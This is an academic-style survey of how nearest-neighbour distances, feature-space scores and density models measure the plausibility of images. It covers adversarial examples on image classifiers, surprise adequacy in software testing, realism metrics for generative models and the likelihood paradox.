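A small distance is better evidence about an image's label than about its realism. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how well distance separates labels by computing the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They used the maximum norm so they could compare the results with perturbation budgets. Their datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a selection of ImageNet classes at reduced size.

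The table gives their results for test images. For the last column, they assigned the labels at random and measured again.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Smallest distance to another class | Average distance to another class | Average with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.274 | 0.271 |
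| ImageNet selection | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.492 | 0.483 |

Even the smallest distances are more than twice the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues excluded a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. They acknowledge that the data distribution may contain closer pairs of images from different classes, but such pairs are too rare to appear in these test sets.

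The closest two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart. A training image altered within the budget is at most 0.031 from the original, so by the triangle inequality it is at least 0.181 from every training image of another class. The change is too small for the score to detect, but for the same reason, copying the label of the nearest training image would always give the right answer for attacked training images. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if all examples of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that chooses the class at the smallest distance correctly labels every point within $r$ of an example.

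The guarantee requires the distance to every possible example of a class, but a training set contains only some of them, which matters for new photographs. With random labels, "another class" includes about nine in ten training images of every kind, so the averages in the last column are close to the average distance to the nearest training image overall. For MNIST, the average distance to other classes is clearly larger than this, but for CIFAR-10 the difference is less than 1%. A new CIFAR-10 photograph is therefore typically about as close to a training image of the wrong class as to any training image. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls it a misalignment problem when an example is closer to one from another class than to its own class.

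This also limits plausibility measures that compare a counterfactual only with its target class. On MNIST, a 9 with a few altered pixels should still be noticeably further from the training 7s than a new, real 7 is. But on CIFAR-10, a photograph of a dog with invisible noise added may be barely further from the training photographs of cats than a new photograph of a cat is, at least in the maximum norm.

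## Nearest-neighbour distance in a network's feature space

Researchers often compare images by their features rather than their pixels, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can put it a large pixel distance from the original. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. For a given image, each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which serve as the image's coordinates in that layer's feature space. If $h(x)$ is the list for an image $x$, the feature distance between images $x$ and $x'$ is $\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2$.

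A network that recognises objects has to give the same answer for different pictures of the same thing, so its later layers may give similar features to images that people see as alike. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compared two sets of features from VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. A late layer worked considerably better for their purposes than a combination of earlier layers, presumably because it depends less on exactly where things are in the picture.

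By the triangle inequality, a small perturbation can change a pixel-based score only slightly, but the same perturbation can change a network's features a lot. Feature distance can therefore reveal attacks that pixel distance misses. However, it is also easier to manipulate. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), adding a small term to the attack's objective cut a feature-distance detector's success rate from 100% to 0%.

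The result also depends on which network supplies the features. The altered 9 that Altmeyer and colleagues' network classified as a 7 probably lies close to real 7s in that network's last layers, because the network's classification depends on those layers. A small distance there would reflect the network's error rather than how much the image looks like a 7. A separate network may not make the same error, but it will have its own weaknesses.

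### Distance and attack success

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, used feature distance to study adversarial training. They suspected that this training protects test images better when they resemble the training set. They scored each test image by its mean distance to the five nearest training images, measured between the features of a late layer.

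They computed the score for unaltered test images, grouped the images by score, and attacked those the network classified correctly. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, most successful attacks were on images far from the training set, and the success rate tended to rise with distance. The trend was the same whether the features came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, it also held with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five.

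These results are consistent with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument that adversarial training teaches a network about the surroundings of its training examples and little else. But unusual images are often harder to classify, so the network may have been close to misclassifying them before the attack. Zhang and colleagues left out misclassified images but not those the network only just got right. Comparing images the network classified with equal confidence would help separate the two explanations.

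They also compared whole datasets. For the distances in the table, they rescaled each feature to a variance of 1 and divided each distance by the square root of the number of features. On this scale, two randomly chosen images are typically about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4, apart.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Average distance to the training set | Attack success rate | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
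| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.399 | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.423 | 6.4% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.672 | 37.9% | 87.0% |

CIFAR-10 has both the largest distance and the highest success rate. The attack succeeded more often on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, even though MNIST's test images are closer to their training set, but it could also change an MNIST pixel by three times as much. With a budget of 0.1 for both, MNIST might have had the lowest success rate, as expected from its smaller distance. The networks also differed between datasets, and the CIFAR-10 features came from a different kind of layer, so the table is weak evidence for or against a link between distance and success rate.

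Zhang and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. To estimate it, they compressed the features to a few dimensions and compared the densities of the training and test images in each class. With features from adversarially trained networks, the estimates were 0.046 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.119 for MNIST and 0.571 for CIFAR-10, the same order as the success rates. But three datasets have only six possible orders, so one match is weak evidence, and the differences in budget affect this comparison too. Zhang and colleagues also describe the estimate as rough.

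### Blind spots

If adversarial training works only near the training data, an attacker could first move an image slightly away from the data and then attack it. Zhang and colleagues did this by changing the contrast and brightness of each test image:

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

The images' pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5, so multiplying them by $\alpha = 0.7$ lowers the contrast. On a scale from 0 to 1, the black background of an MNIST digit rises from 0 to 0.15, a dark grey, and the white strokes fall from 1 to 0.85. A positive $\beta$ brightens the whole image.

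With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0$, an adversarially trained network classified 98.4% of the digits correctly, slightly more than its 98.2% on the originals. But the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 98.6%. Because lower contrast makes the same perturbation relatively larger, Zhang and colleagues also tried reducing the perturbation budget from 0.3 to $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and 82.45% of attacks still succeeded. Networks with certified defences had the same weakness. For one, a milder change of contrast and brightness raised the success rate on MNIST from 2.15% to 86.35%.

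Zhang and colleagues call such images blind spots. They define a blind spot as an image that is far from every training example in some feature space but still belongs to the true data distribution, because people recognise it easily. This definition treats valid images as realistic, but a dimmed digit is valid without being a plausible sample of MNIST, where backgrounds are black.

Zhang and colleagues' own score does not show that the dimmed digits are far from the training data either. They found almost the same distribution of distances before and after dimming, and concluded that the score could not reliably detect the change. This is probably because the network's features hardly depend on contrast, which would also explain why its accuracy did not fall. Feature distance helped to predict which unaltered test images were vulnerable, but it did not reliably detect dimming, which made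 nearly all of them vulnerable.

Pixel distance would probably have detected it. A typical new digit is about 3.7 from its nearest training image. If every pixel were either black or white, dimming the digit would increase this to

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 3.7^2 + 784 \times 0.15^2} \approx 5.2$$

#### A simpler explanation

The published success rates suggest that background brightness matters more than distance from the training data. During adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, an attack can raise a black background to at most 0.3, so the network can learn to treat anything darker than that as background. On a digit with a grey background, the attack starts from a higher value and can exceed 0.3. The table lists every combination that Zhang and colleagues tried on this network, in order of the brightest background the attack could reach.

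| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Background before the attack | Budget | Brightest background possible | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
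| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.85% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98.60% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.55% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.95% |

The success rate never falls as the possible brightness rises. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives an almost equally regular order. The contrast change and the attack together can therefore alter the original background by more than the network's training covered, even with the reduced budget. That makes the result less surprising, but it is still a real weakness, because the network classifies the greyer digits correctly while its resistance to attack depends on the background being black.

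### Checking the neighbours' labels

The labels of the nearest training images can also show whether the training data support a network's answer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search every layer for the 75 training images whose activations are most similar to those of the input $x$. For each possible label $j$, they count the neighbours that have a different label:

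$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \#\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the 75 neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. Papernot and McDaniel calibrate this count on held-out images, as one can with pixel distances. The score for label $j$ is the share of held-out images whose count for their correct label is at least $\alpha(x, j)$. The prediction is the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility.

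For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are 8s, the count for "8" is 60, the number of neighbours with other labels. If only 5% of held-out images have a count of 60 or more, the prediction "8" has a credibility of 5%.

#### Results on unfamiliar and attacked images

On ordinary test images, the method was about as accurate as the network alone. Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images where a highly credible prediction disagreed with the official label, and found digits with wrong or ambiguous labels.

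When a network trained on MNIST digits was given images of letters instead, its predictions had an average credibility of 6%, while the network's own probability for its chosen answer averaged 33%. These two numbers are on different scales, because the network assigns most genuine digits a probability above 80%, whereas their credibility varies more. The 6% is easier to interpret on its own because credibility is calibrated, so no more than about 6% of genuine digits should score that low.

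On adversarial examples, the method's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. The neighbours' labels were right for 94.4% of the MNIST images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, but for only 16.8% of those altered by an iterative attack similar to projected gradient descent. Each attack reduced the network's own accuracy to 0.7%. Most of the method's wrong answers had low credibility, so a user could still reject many of them.

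The neighbours can recover the right label because the early layers behave somewhat like pixel space. In those layers, an image with a small perturbation still lies among training images of its original class, and it moves towards the wrong class only in later layers. The method uses this disagreement between layers as a warning. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, point out that their method leaves the network unchanged and that they do not claim to have made it robust.

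#### Agreement and closeness

Credibility depends on the labels of the nearest neighbours, not on how far away those neighbours are. An image could be far from all the training data and still have only 8s among its nearest neighbours, which would make the prediction "8" highly credible. The method is therefore better at detecting ambiguous images than strange ones whose neighbours agree.

The neighbours may also resemble the input in ways largely unrelated to its label. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an ImageNet classifier labelled "basketball". Its nearest training images from that class showed basketball players, often with a similarly coloured ball in the air. After they cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed tennis players dressed in white against a green background. Clothing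 colour and the players' poses seem to have brought these images close in feature space.

### Surprise adequacy in software testing

Software testers use these distances differently. They look for inputs on which a network is likely to fail, so they may want inputs unlike the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, call an input surprising if its activations differ from those of the training data. They recommend tests with a wide range of surprise but set an upper limit, because an extremely surprising input may be irrelevant, as a traffic sign would be to a classifier of animal photographs.

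Their distance-based score is a ratio:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|h(x) - h(a)\|_2}{\|h(a) - h(b)\|_2}$$

Here $a$ is the nearest training image that the network assigns to the same class as $x$, and $b$ is the training image from any other predicted class that is nearest to $a$. Dividing by the distance between $a$ and $b$ makes the score higher where classes are close together. Kim and colleagues also propose a likelihood-based score, which is high if few training images have activations similar to those of $x$. *MetaSel* (2025) describes a newer version based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activations vary in each direction.

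In Kim and colleagues' experiments, networks made more mistakes on more surprising test images. They measured how well surprise separates attacked images from clean ones using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. With the distance-based score and all layers together, the area was 97% to 99% on MNIST, depending on the attack, and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10.

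#### Choosing a layer

Results from single layers varied much more. In one late layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the likelihood-based score separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly (99.8%) for one version of an iterative attack but did little better than guessing (51.9%) for another. A tester who does not know which attack to expect cannot pick the best layer in advance.

In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, the area for Carlini and Wagner's attack was 38%, so the attacked digits looked less surprising than genuine ones. This can happen if an attack moves an image's activations into the middle of the wrong class, where they look more typical than those of many real members. The distance-based score had an area of 99.1% for the same layer and attack.

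#### Retraining and realistic changes

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same network on MNIST 100 times with different random starting values. This randomness alone made the area under the ROC curve for the likelihood-based score on attacked digits vary from 88% to 96%. The distance-based score was more stable. It also worked almost as well with only a third of the training images, which matters because comparing every test image with every training image is slow.

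Weiss and colleagues also tested corruptions that they consider realistic, such as changes of contrast or extra marks on the picture.

| Score | Average area, attacked digits | Average area, corrupted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | 97% | 84% |
| Likelihood-based | 92% | 78% |

Both scores separated attacked digits from clean ones more easily than they separated corrupted digits from clean ones. An attack is designed to change the network's output, so it usually changes the activations too, whereas a change of contrast may have little effect on them. Surprise therefore reflects how differently the network processes an image, which may not match how strange the image looks to a person.

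This is less of a problem for testers who only want to find faults. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) counted the different kinds of mistake among attacked images, such as a 7 misread as a 1, and found that distance-based surprise was among the best methods for finding a wide variety of them. Surprise scores also remain a common baseline. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) includes six versions among its 23 existing methods for choosing which inputs to test first.

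### Scores that adjust to local spacing

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues designed a realism score for images from generative models that, like Laugel and colleagues' ratio for counterfactuals, allows for how closely spaced the data are. They draw a sphere around each real image $r$ that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, usually with $k = 3$. The realism score of a generated image $g$ is

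$$R(g) = \max_r \frac{\text{radius of the sphere around } r}{\|h(g) - h(r)\|_2}$$

If $R$ is at least 1, the generated image lies inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of generated images for which this is true. In tests with a generator trained on ImageNet, images with a high $R$ usually showed a clear object, while images with a low $R$ often showed one distorted beyond recognition.

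#### Outliers

The weakness of the score is that an unusual real image has a very large sphere. Suppose real images in a crowded region have spheres of radius 1, and an isolated real image has a sphere of radius 10. A generated image at distance 2 from its neighbour in the crowded region scores 0.5, but one at distance 5 from the isolated image scores 2. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, reports a related problem with plain feature distances. Using one neighbour worked poorly because of outliers among the reference images. Using more neighbours worked better, and the results were similar for any number from 10 to 50.

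Kynkäänniemi and colleagues handle outliers by ignoring the larger half of the spheres when they compute the realism score. This makes the scores more consistent, but rare real images no longer count as evidence that similar images are realistic. Among generated faces, low-scoring images often contained hats, microphones or varied backgrounds. The researchers suggest that the generator drew these poorly, but a well-drawn hat could also score low if few real faces in the dataset had one. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (2023) warns that "realism" is a misleading name for closeness to a dataset, because a dataset rarely covers everything realistic.

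The score cannot identify rare images either. *Rarity Score* (2022) explains that an image in a crowded region can also get a high score if it is extremely close to a real image.

#### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues keep all the spheres but count how many of them contain each generated image. For $N$ real images and $M$ generated ones, their density score is

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \#\{i : g_j \text{ lies in the sphere around } r_i\}$$

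An image near one outlier adds little to the total because it lies in only one large sphere, while an image in a crowded region may lie in many. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) notes that the score is not a probability density, despite its name.

A perfect generator, whose images come from the same distribution as the real ones, also has a known expected density of exactly 1, whatever the distribution or the number of dimensions. Among the $N$ distances from one real image to the other $N - 1$ real images and to one generated image, the generated image's distance is equally likely to have any rank. The generated image is therefore among the $k$ nearest, and inside the real image's sphere, with probability $k/N$. Across all $N$ spheres, the expected number that contain it is $k$, which density divides by $k$ to give 1.

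Precision has no such simple reference value. When Naeem and colleagues drew both the real and the generated points from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was only 0.68, meaning that almost a third of the generated points were counted as unrealistic. They then added one outlier to the real points and gradually moved the generated points towards it. Precision began to rise, although the generated points were moving away from nearly all the real data. The outlier hardly affected density.

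A related score, coverage, is the share of real images whose spheres contain at least one generated image. It measures how much of the variety in the real data a generator reproduces, so it cannot rate a single image.

#### Density scores of attacked images

Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, applied density and coverage to attacked images, mainly using distances between images in pixel space. On a set of tissue images, clean images had a density of 0.83. A single-step attack raised it to as much as 4.56, and an attack that searches along the decision boundary raised it to 10.12. With $k = 5$, an average image from the boundary attack lay inside about 50 spheres, compared with about four for a clean image. On MNIST, the boundary attack instead lowered density from about 1 to between 0.11 and 0.22.

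Venkatesh and Steinbach treat any large departure from the clean value as a possible sign of an attack, so both results are useful to them. The higher values are a problem for judging realism, because the attacked tissue images score far better than genuine ones. One possible reason is that images near the middle of the data fall inside many spheres at once, just as an average image has the best mean distance to its class.

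#### Unsuitable features

Density also depends on the features. Naeem and colleagues generated convincing MNIST digits and measured their density. It was only 0.047 with features from a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet photographs, but 0.491 with features from the same network with random weights, which fits the quality of the digits better. Features that work well for photographs can therefore give misleading distances for other kinds of image.

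#### Recent criticism

Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran sanity checks on the scores used to measure the realism and variety of generated images, and every score failed many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes modified versions of density and coverage in response. It also reports rerunning the checks with the original code and getting seven outcomes that differed from the published ones, which it attributes to different random seeds. The checks use only synthetic data, so they can expose a faulty formula but cannot test whether a network's features match what people see in real photographs.

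## Density and typicality as tests of plausibility

Nearest-neighbour scores compare an input with a few nearby training examples. A density model uses the whole training set to estimate how the data's probability is distributed over all possible inputs. Density is probability per unit of volume. Integrating it over a region gives the region's probability, but the density at a single point is not a probability and can be far greater than 1.

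The simplest test rejects an input if its likelihood, the density that a model gives it, is below a threshold. As Li, Wang and colleagues note in *Resultant* (2024), researchers commonly choose a threshold that lets about 95% of ordinary data pass. Likelihoods are usually reported as logarithms.

### How models estimate density

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training example and averages the bumps. With normal distributions of width $h$ as the bumps, the estimate for an input $x$ with $n$ values is

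$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{n/2}} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x_i\|_2^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

When $h$ is small, the nearest example dominates the sum, so ranking inputs by this density is almost the same as ranking them by nearest-neighbour distance and has the same weaknesses.

Autoregressive models predict an image one value at a time:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

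PixelCNN works through an image row by row and gives a probability to each of the 256 levels that the next colour value could take. The product of the probabilities given to the actual values is therefore a true probability for the whole image rather than a density. Language models score text in the same way.

A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$. Training makes these numbers follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard normal distribution. The density of the image is then

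$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

Diffusion models learn the score, the gradient of the log-density of images with added noise. The score points in the direction that makes a noisy image more probable, and following it step by step turns noise into an image. The same process can also be run as a kind of flow, which gives a likelihood for an image.

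A diffusion model that met its training objective exactly would only reproduce its training images. In *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) attribute real models' ability to produce new images to smoothing. They treat the network's imprecision as an average of the score over nearby points, which amounts to averaging the log-density, whereas a kernel estimate averages the density itself. The difference matters near the edge of the data manifold. If half the nearby points have a density of 1 and the other half a density of $10^{-100}$, the average density is 0.5, but averaging the logarithms gives $10^{-50}$. Kernel estimates therefore spread probability off the manifold, while diffusion models mostly spread it along the manifold. Farghly and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for flat manifolds and approximately for curved ones.

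They also show that the same training points can lead to different manifolds, depending on the directions in which the model smooths. When data are scarce, the learned manifold therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

Researchers often report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a more likely image. This measure is also roughly how many bits per value an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the image.

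### Adversarial noise lowers the likelihood

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) suggested in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples lie mainly where the data distribution has low probability. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to score images whose pixel values had been changed by up to 8/255. Four sets of images came from attacks on a classifier, and a fifth had only random noise added. The images in every set tended to have lower likelihoods than clean images, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

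Song and colleagues turned the likelihood into a test by calculating the share of training images that were no more probable than the input, much as one might calibrate a nearest-neighbour distance. The test worked best against attacks that used most of the perturbation budget, and less well against attacks that minimized the change.

The same budget typically increases the distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 training image by less than 2%. PixelCNN is more sensitive because it predicts each value from those before it, and noise makes every value slightly harder to predict. If each of the 3,072 values needs an extra tenth of a bit to encode, the total rises by 307 bits.

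Random noise also lowered the likelihood, but the classifier still recognised 87% of the noisy images, compared with 92% of clean ones. The test therefore detects noise, whether or not the noise fools a classifier. Song and colleagues also found that changes that raise the probability PixelCNN assigns to an image are harder to detect than changes that lower it.

Song and colleagues then built a defence that moves each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reduced the defence's accuracy to 9% with an attack designed for it. Song and colleagues had warned that if the defence could change images too much, it would turn them all into the single most probable image. That image would be useless to a classifier, so the highest probability does not indicate the greatest realism.

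### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then compared its likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 images and for the house numbers in SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers, which are unlike anything in the training set. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension) than to new pictures of clothing (2.958).

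PixelCNN showed the same pattern, as did variational autoencoders, which estimate the likelihood only approximately. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models didn't correct it, and the gap was present throughout training. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood. Researchers speak of a paradox because the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a higher likelihood.

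#### A preference for simple images

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the data. Suppose that the familiar images, from a distribution $p^*$, and the unfamiliar ones, from $q$, have the same average image $x_0$. For covariance matrices $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$, the difference in average log-likelihood is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

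If the log-density curves downwards in every direction from $x_0$, images that vary less around $x_0$ tend to have higher density. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less in all three colour channels. For a simplified Glow, in which the stretching term is the same for every image, the formula therefore gives house numbers a higher likelihood on average, whatever the network's parameters. The formula is only a crude local approximation, and the result does not cover the full model, but it correctly predicts that turning images greyer makes them more likely. The most likely inputs were images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

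Diffusion models also assign higher density to simpler images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images with the highest density and found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. For photographs of faces, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the size of the image's PNG file, which they used as a measure of its information content, so likelihood mostly measured how simple a picture was. Blurred and generic images also score well on nearest-neighbour distance.

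A more accurate model of the data does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted normal distributions to a network's features of ImageNet photographs, then deliberately made the fit worse, which steadily improved detection of unfamiliar images. The problem may be less common outside image data, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as rare in tabular data.

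### High density but little probability

A model can assign a high density to images of house numbers and still never generate one, because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) that simple images lie in regions with very little volume.

They illustrate this with a model made of two normal distributions in three dimensions. The familiar data form a thin disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller one, $\varepsilon$, in the third. The unfamiliar data form a thin needle, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two. The model draws a share $\delta$ of its samples from the needle. At the centres of the two shapes, the densities have the ratio

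$$\frac{p(\text{needle})}{p(\text{disc})} = \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta} \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the needle's centre is about 1,000 times as dense as the disc's, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

The needle spreads in one direction and the disc in two, so Kamkari and colleagues also check local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model spreads its probability around an input. For a flow, they measure how far a small change in each direction of $z$ moves the image, and count the directions with a noticeable effect. For a diffusion model, they use the fact that the score near the manifold points towards it, so the directions in which the score varies are those that lead off the manifold. Subtracting the number of these directions from the number of pixel values gives the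 dimension. An image passes only if its likelihood and local dimension are both high enough.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 50%.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood alone | Flow, both checks | Diffusion model, likelihood alone | Diffusion model, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% | 36.0% | 64.8% |
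| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% | 24.0% | 91.2% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the method with two thresholds. The area uses the best pair of thresholds for each rate of false alarms. One pair ignores the local dimension, so the combined result can never be worse than the likelihood alone. In practice, someone without examples of the unfamiliar images would have to guess both thresholds. Reversing the flow's ranking would also have scored 93.7% on the first pair of datasets, but it would have failed on the last. The main advantage of the second check is that the same rule works in both directions.

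Li and colleagues point out that many other newer scores do worse than plain likelihood on pairs where likelihood already works. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests, dividing the likelihood by that of a second model reduced the flow's result on the last pair from 98.7% to 30.2%.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the paradox. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists explanations based on the geometry of high dimensions, on errors in the estimated density, and on models' reliance on low-level features that different datasets share. Kamkari and colleagues doubt that poor fit is the cause, because the models they tested also gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than images the models had generated themselves. Their geometric account explains how a high density and a negligible probability can coexist, but not why the density is high for images of house numbers in particular. To explain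 that, they cite earlier evidence that flows respond to correlations between neighbouring pixels, which many kinds of image have in common.

### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Even the true density is a problematic test of plausibility, because it depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, whose density is $e^{-x}$ for positive $x$. The density is 1 at $x = 0$ and only 0.00005 at $x = 10$, so $x = 10$ seems far less plausible. But the same data can be recorded as $y = e^{-x}$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so every value has a density of 1.

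Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalise this example. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. One can make any density uniform by replacing each coordinate with the probability of a smaller value, given the coordinates before it. The transformed points have a constant density of 1 on the $n$-dimensional unit cube. This transformation loses no information, but afterwards a density threshold cannot tell any two inputs apart.

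The new density can also match any positive score $s(x)$ that one chooses, as long as the score stays above some fixed positive number. It is enough to change the last coordinate:

$$z_n = \int_0^{x_n} \frac{p_X(x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}, t)}{s(x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}, t)}\,dt$$

The derivative of $z_n$ with respect to $x_n$ is $p_X/s$, so dividing the old density by it gives $s$. One could therefore choose coordinates in which a density threshold accepts every anomaly and rejects ordinary inputs.

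Requiring the transformed data to follow a standard normal distribution does not solve the problem. For any two points, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous, invertible transformation that swaps the points' densities but leaves the distribution as a whole unchanged. Two flows could therefore fit the data equally well but differ in which of two images they place nearer the centre.

They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all the pixels in an image are very dark, and about one in a thousand is white. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but the dark pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. A density threshold would instead single out a few pixels of a particular dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice.

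#### Whether the verdict should depend on the coordinates

These results count against density only if one accepts what Le Lan and Dinh call a principle of invariance. It requires that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, the judgment about an input stay the same under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. They argue that whether a photograph is anomalous depends on what was in front of the camera, not on the file format. A perfect classifier meets this requirement because it can undo the change of coordinates and give the same label.

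The principle is very demanding. Nearest-neighbour distance violates it, because stretching one coordinate can change which example is nearest. Perturbation budgets violate it too, because a change of 8/255 is small only on a particular brightness scale, so applying the principle strictly would rule out the usual definition of a small attack. The transformations in the proofs are also artificial, since constructing them requires knowing the density itself. Pixel brightness, by contrast, has at least a rough connection with what people see.

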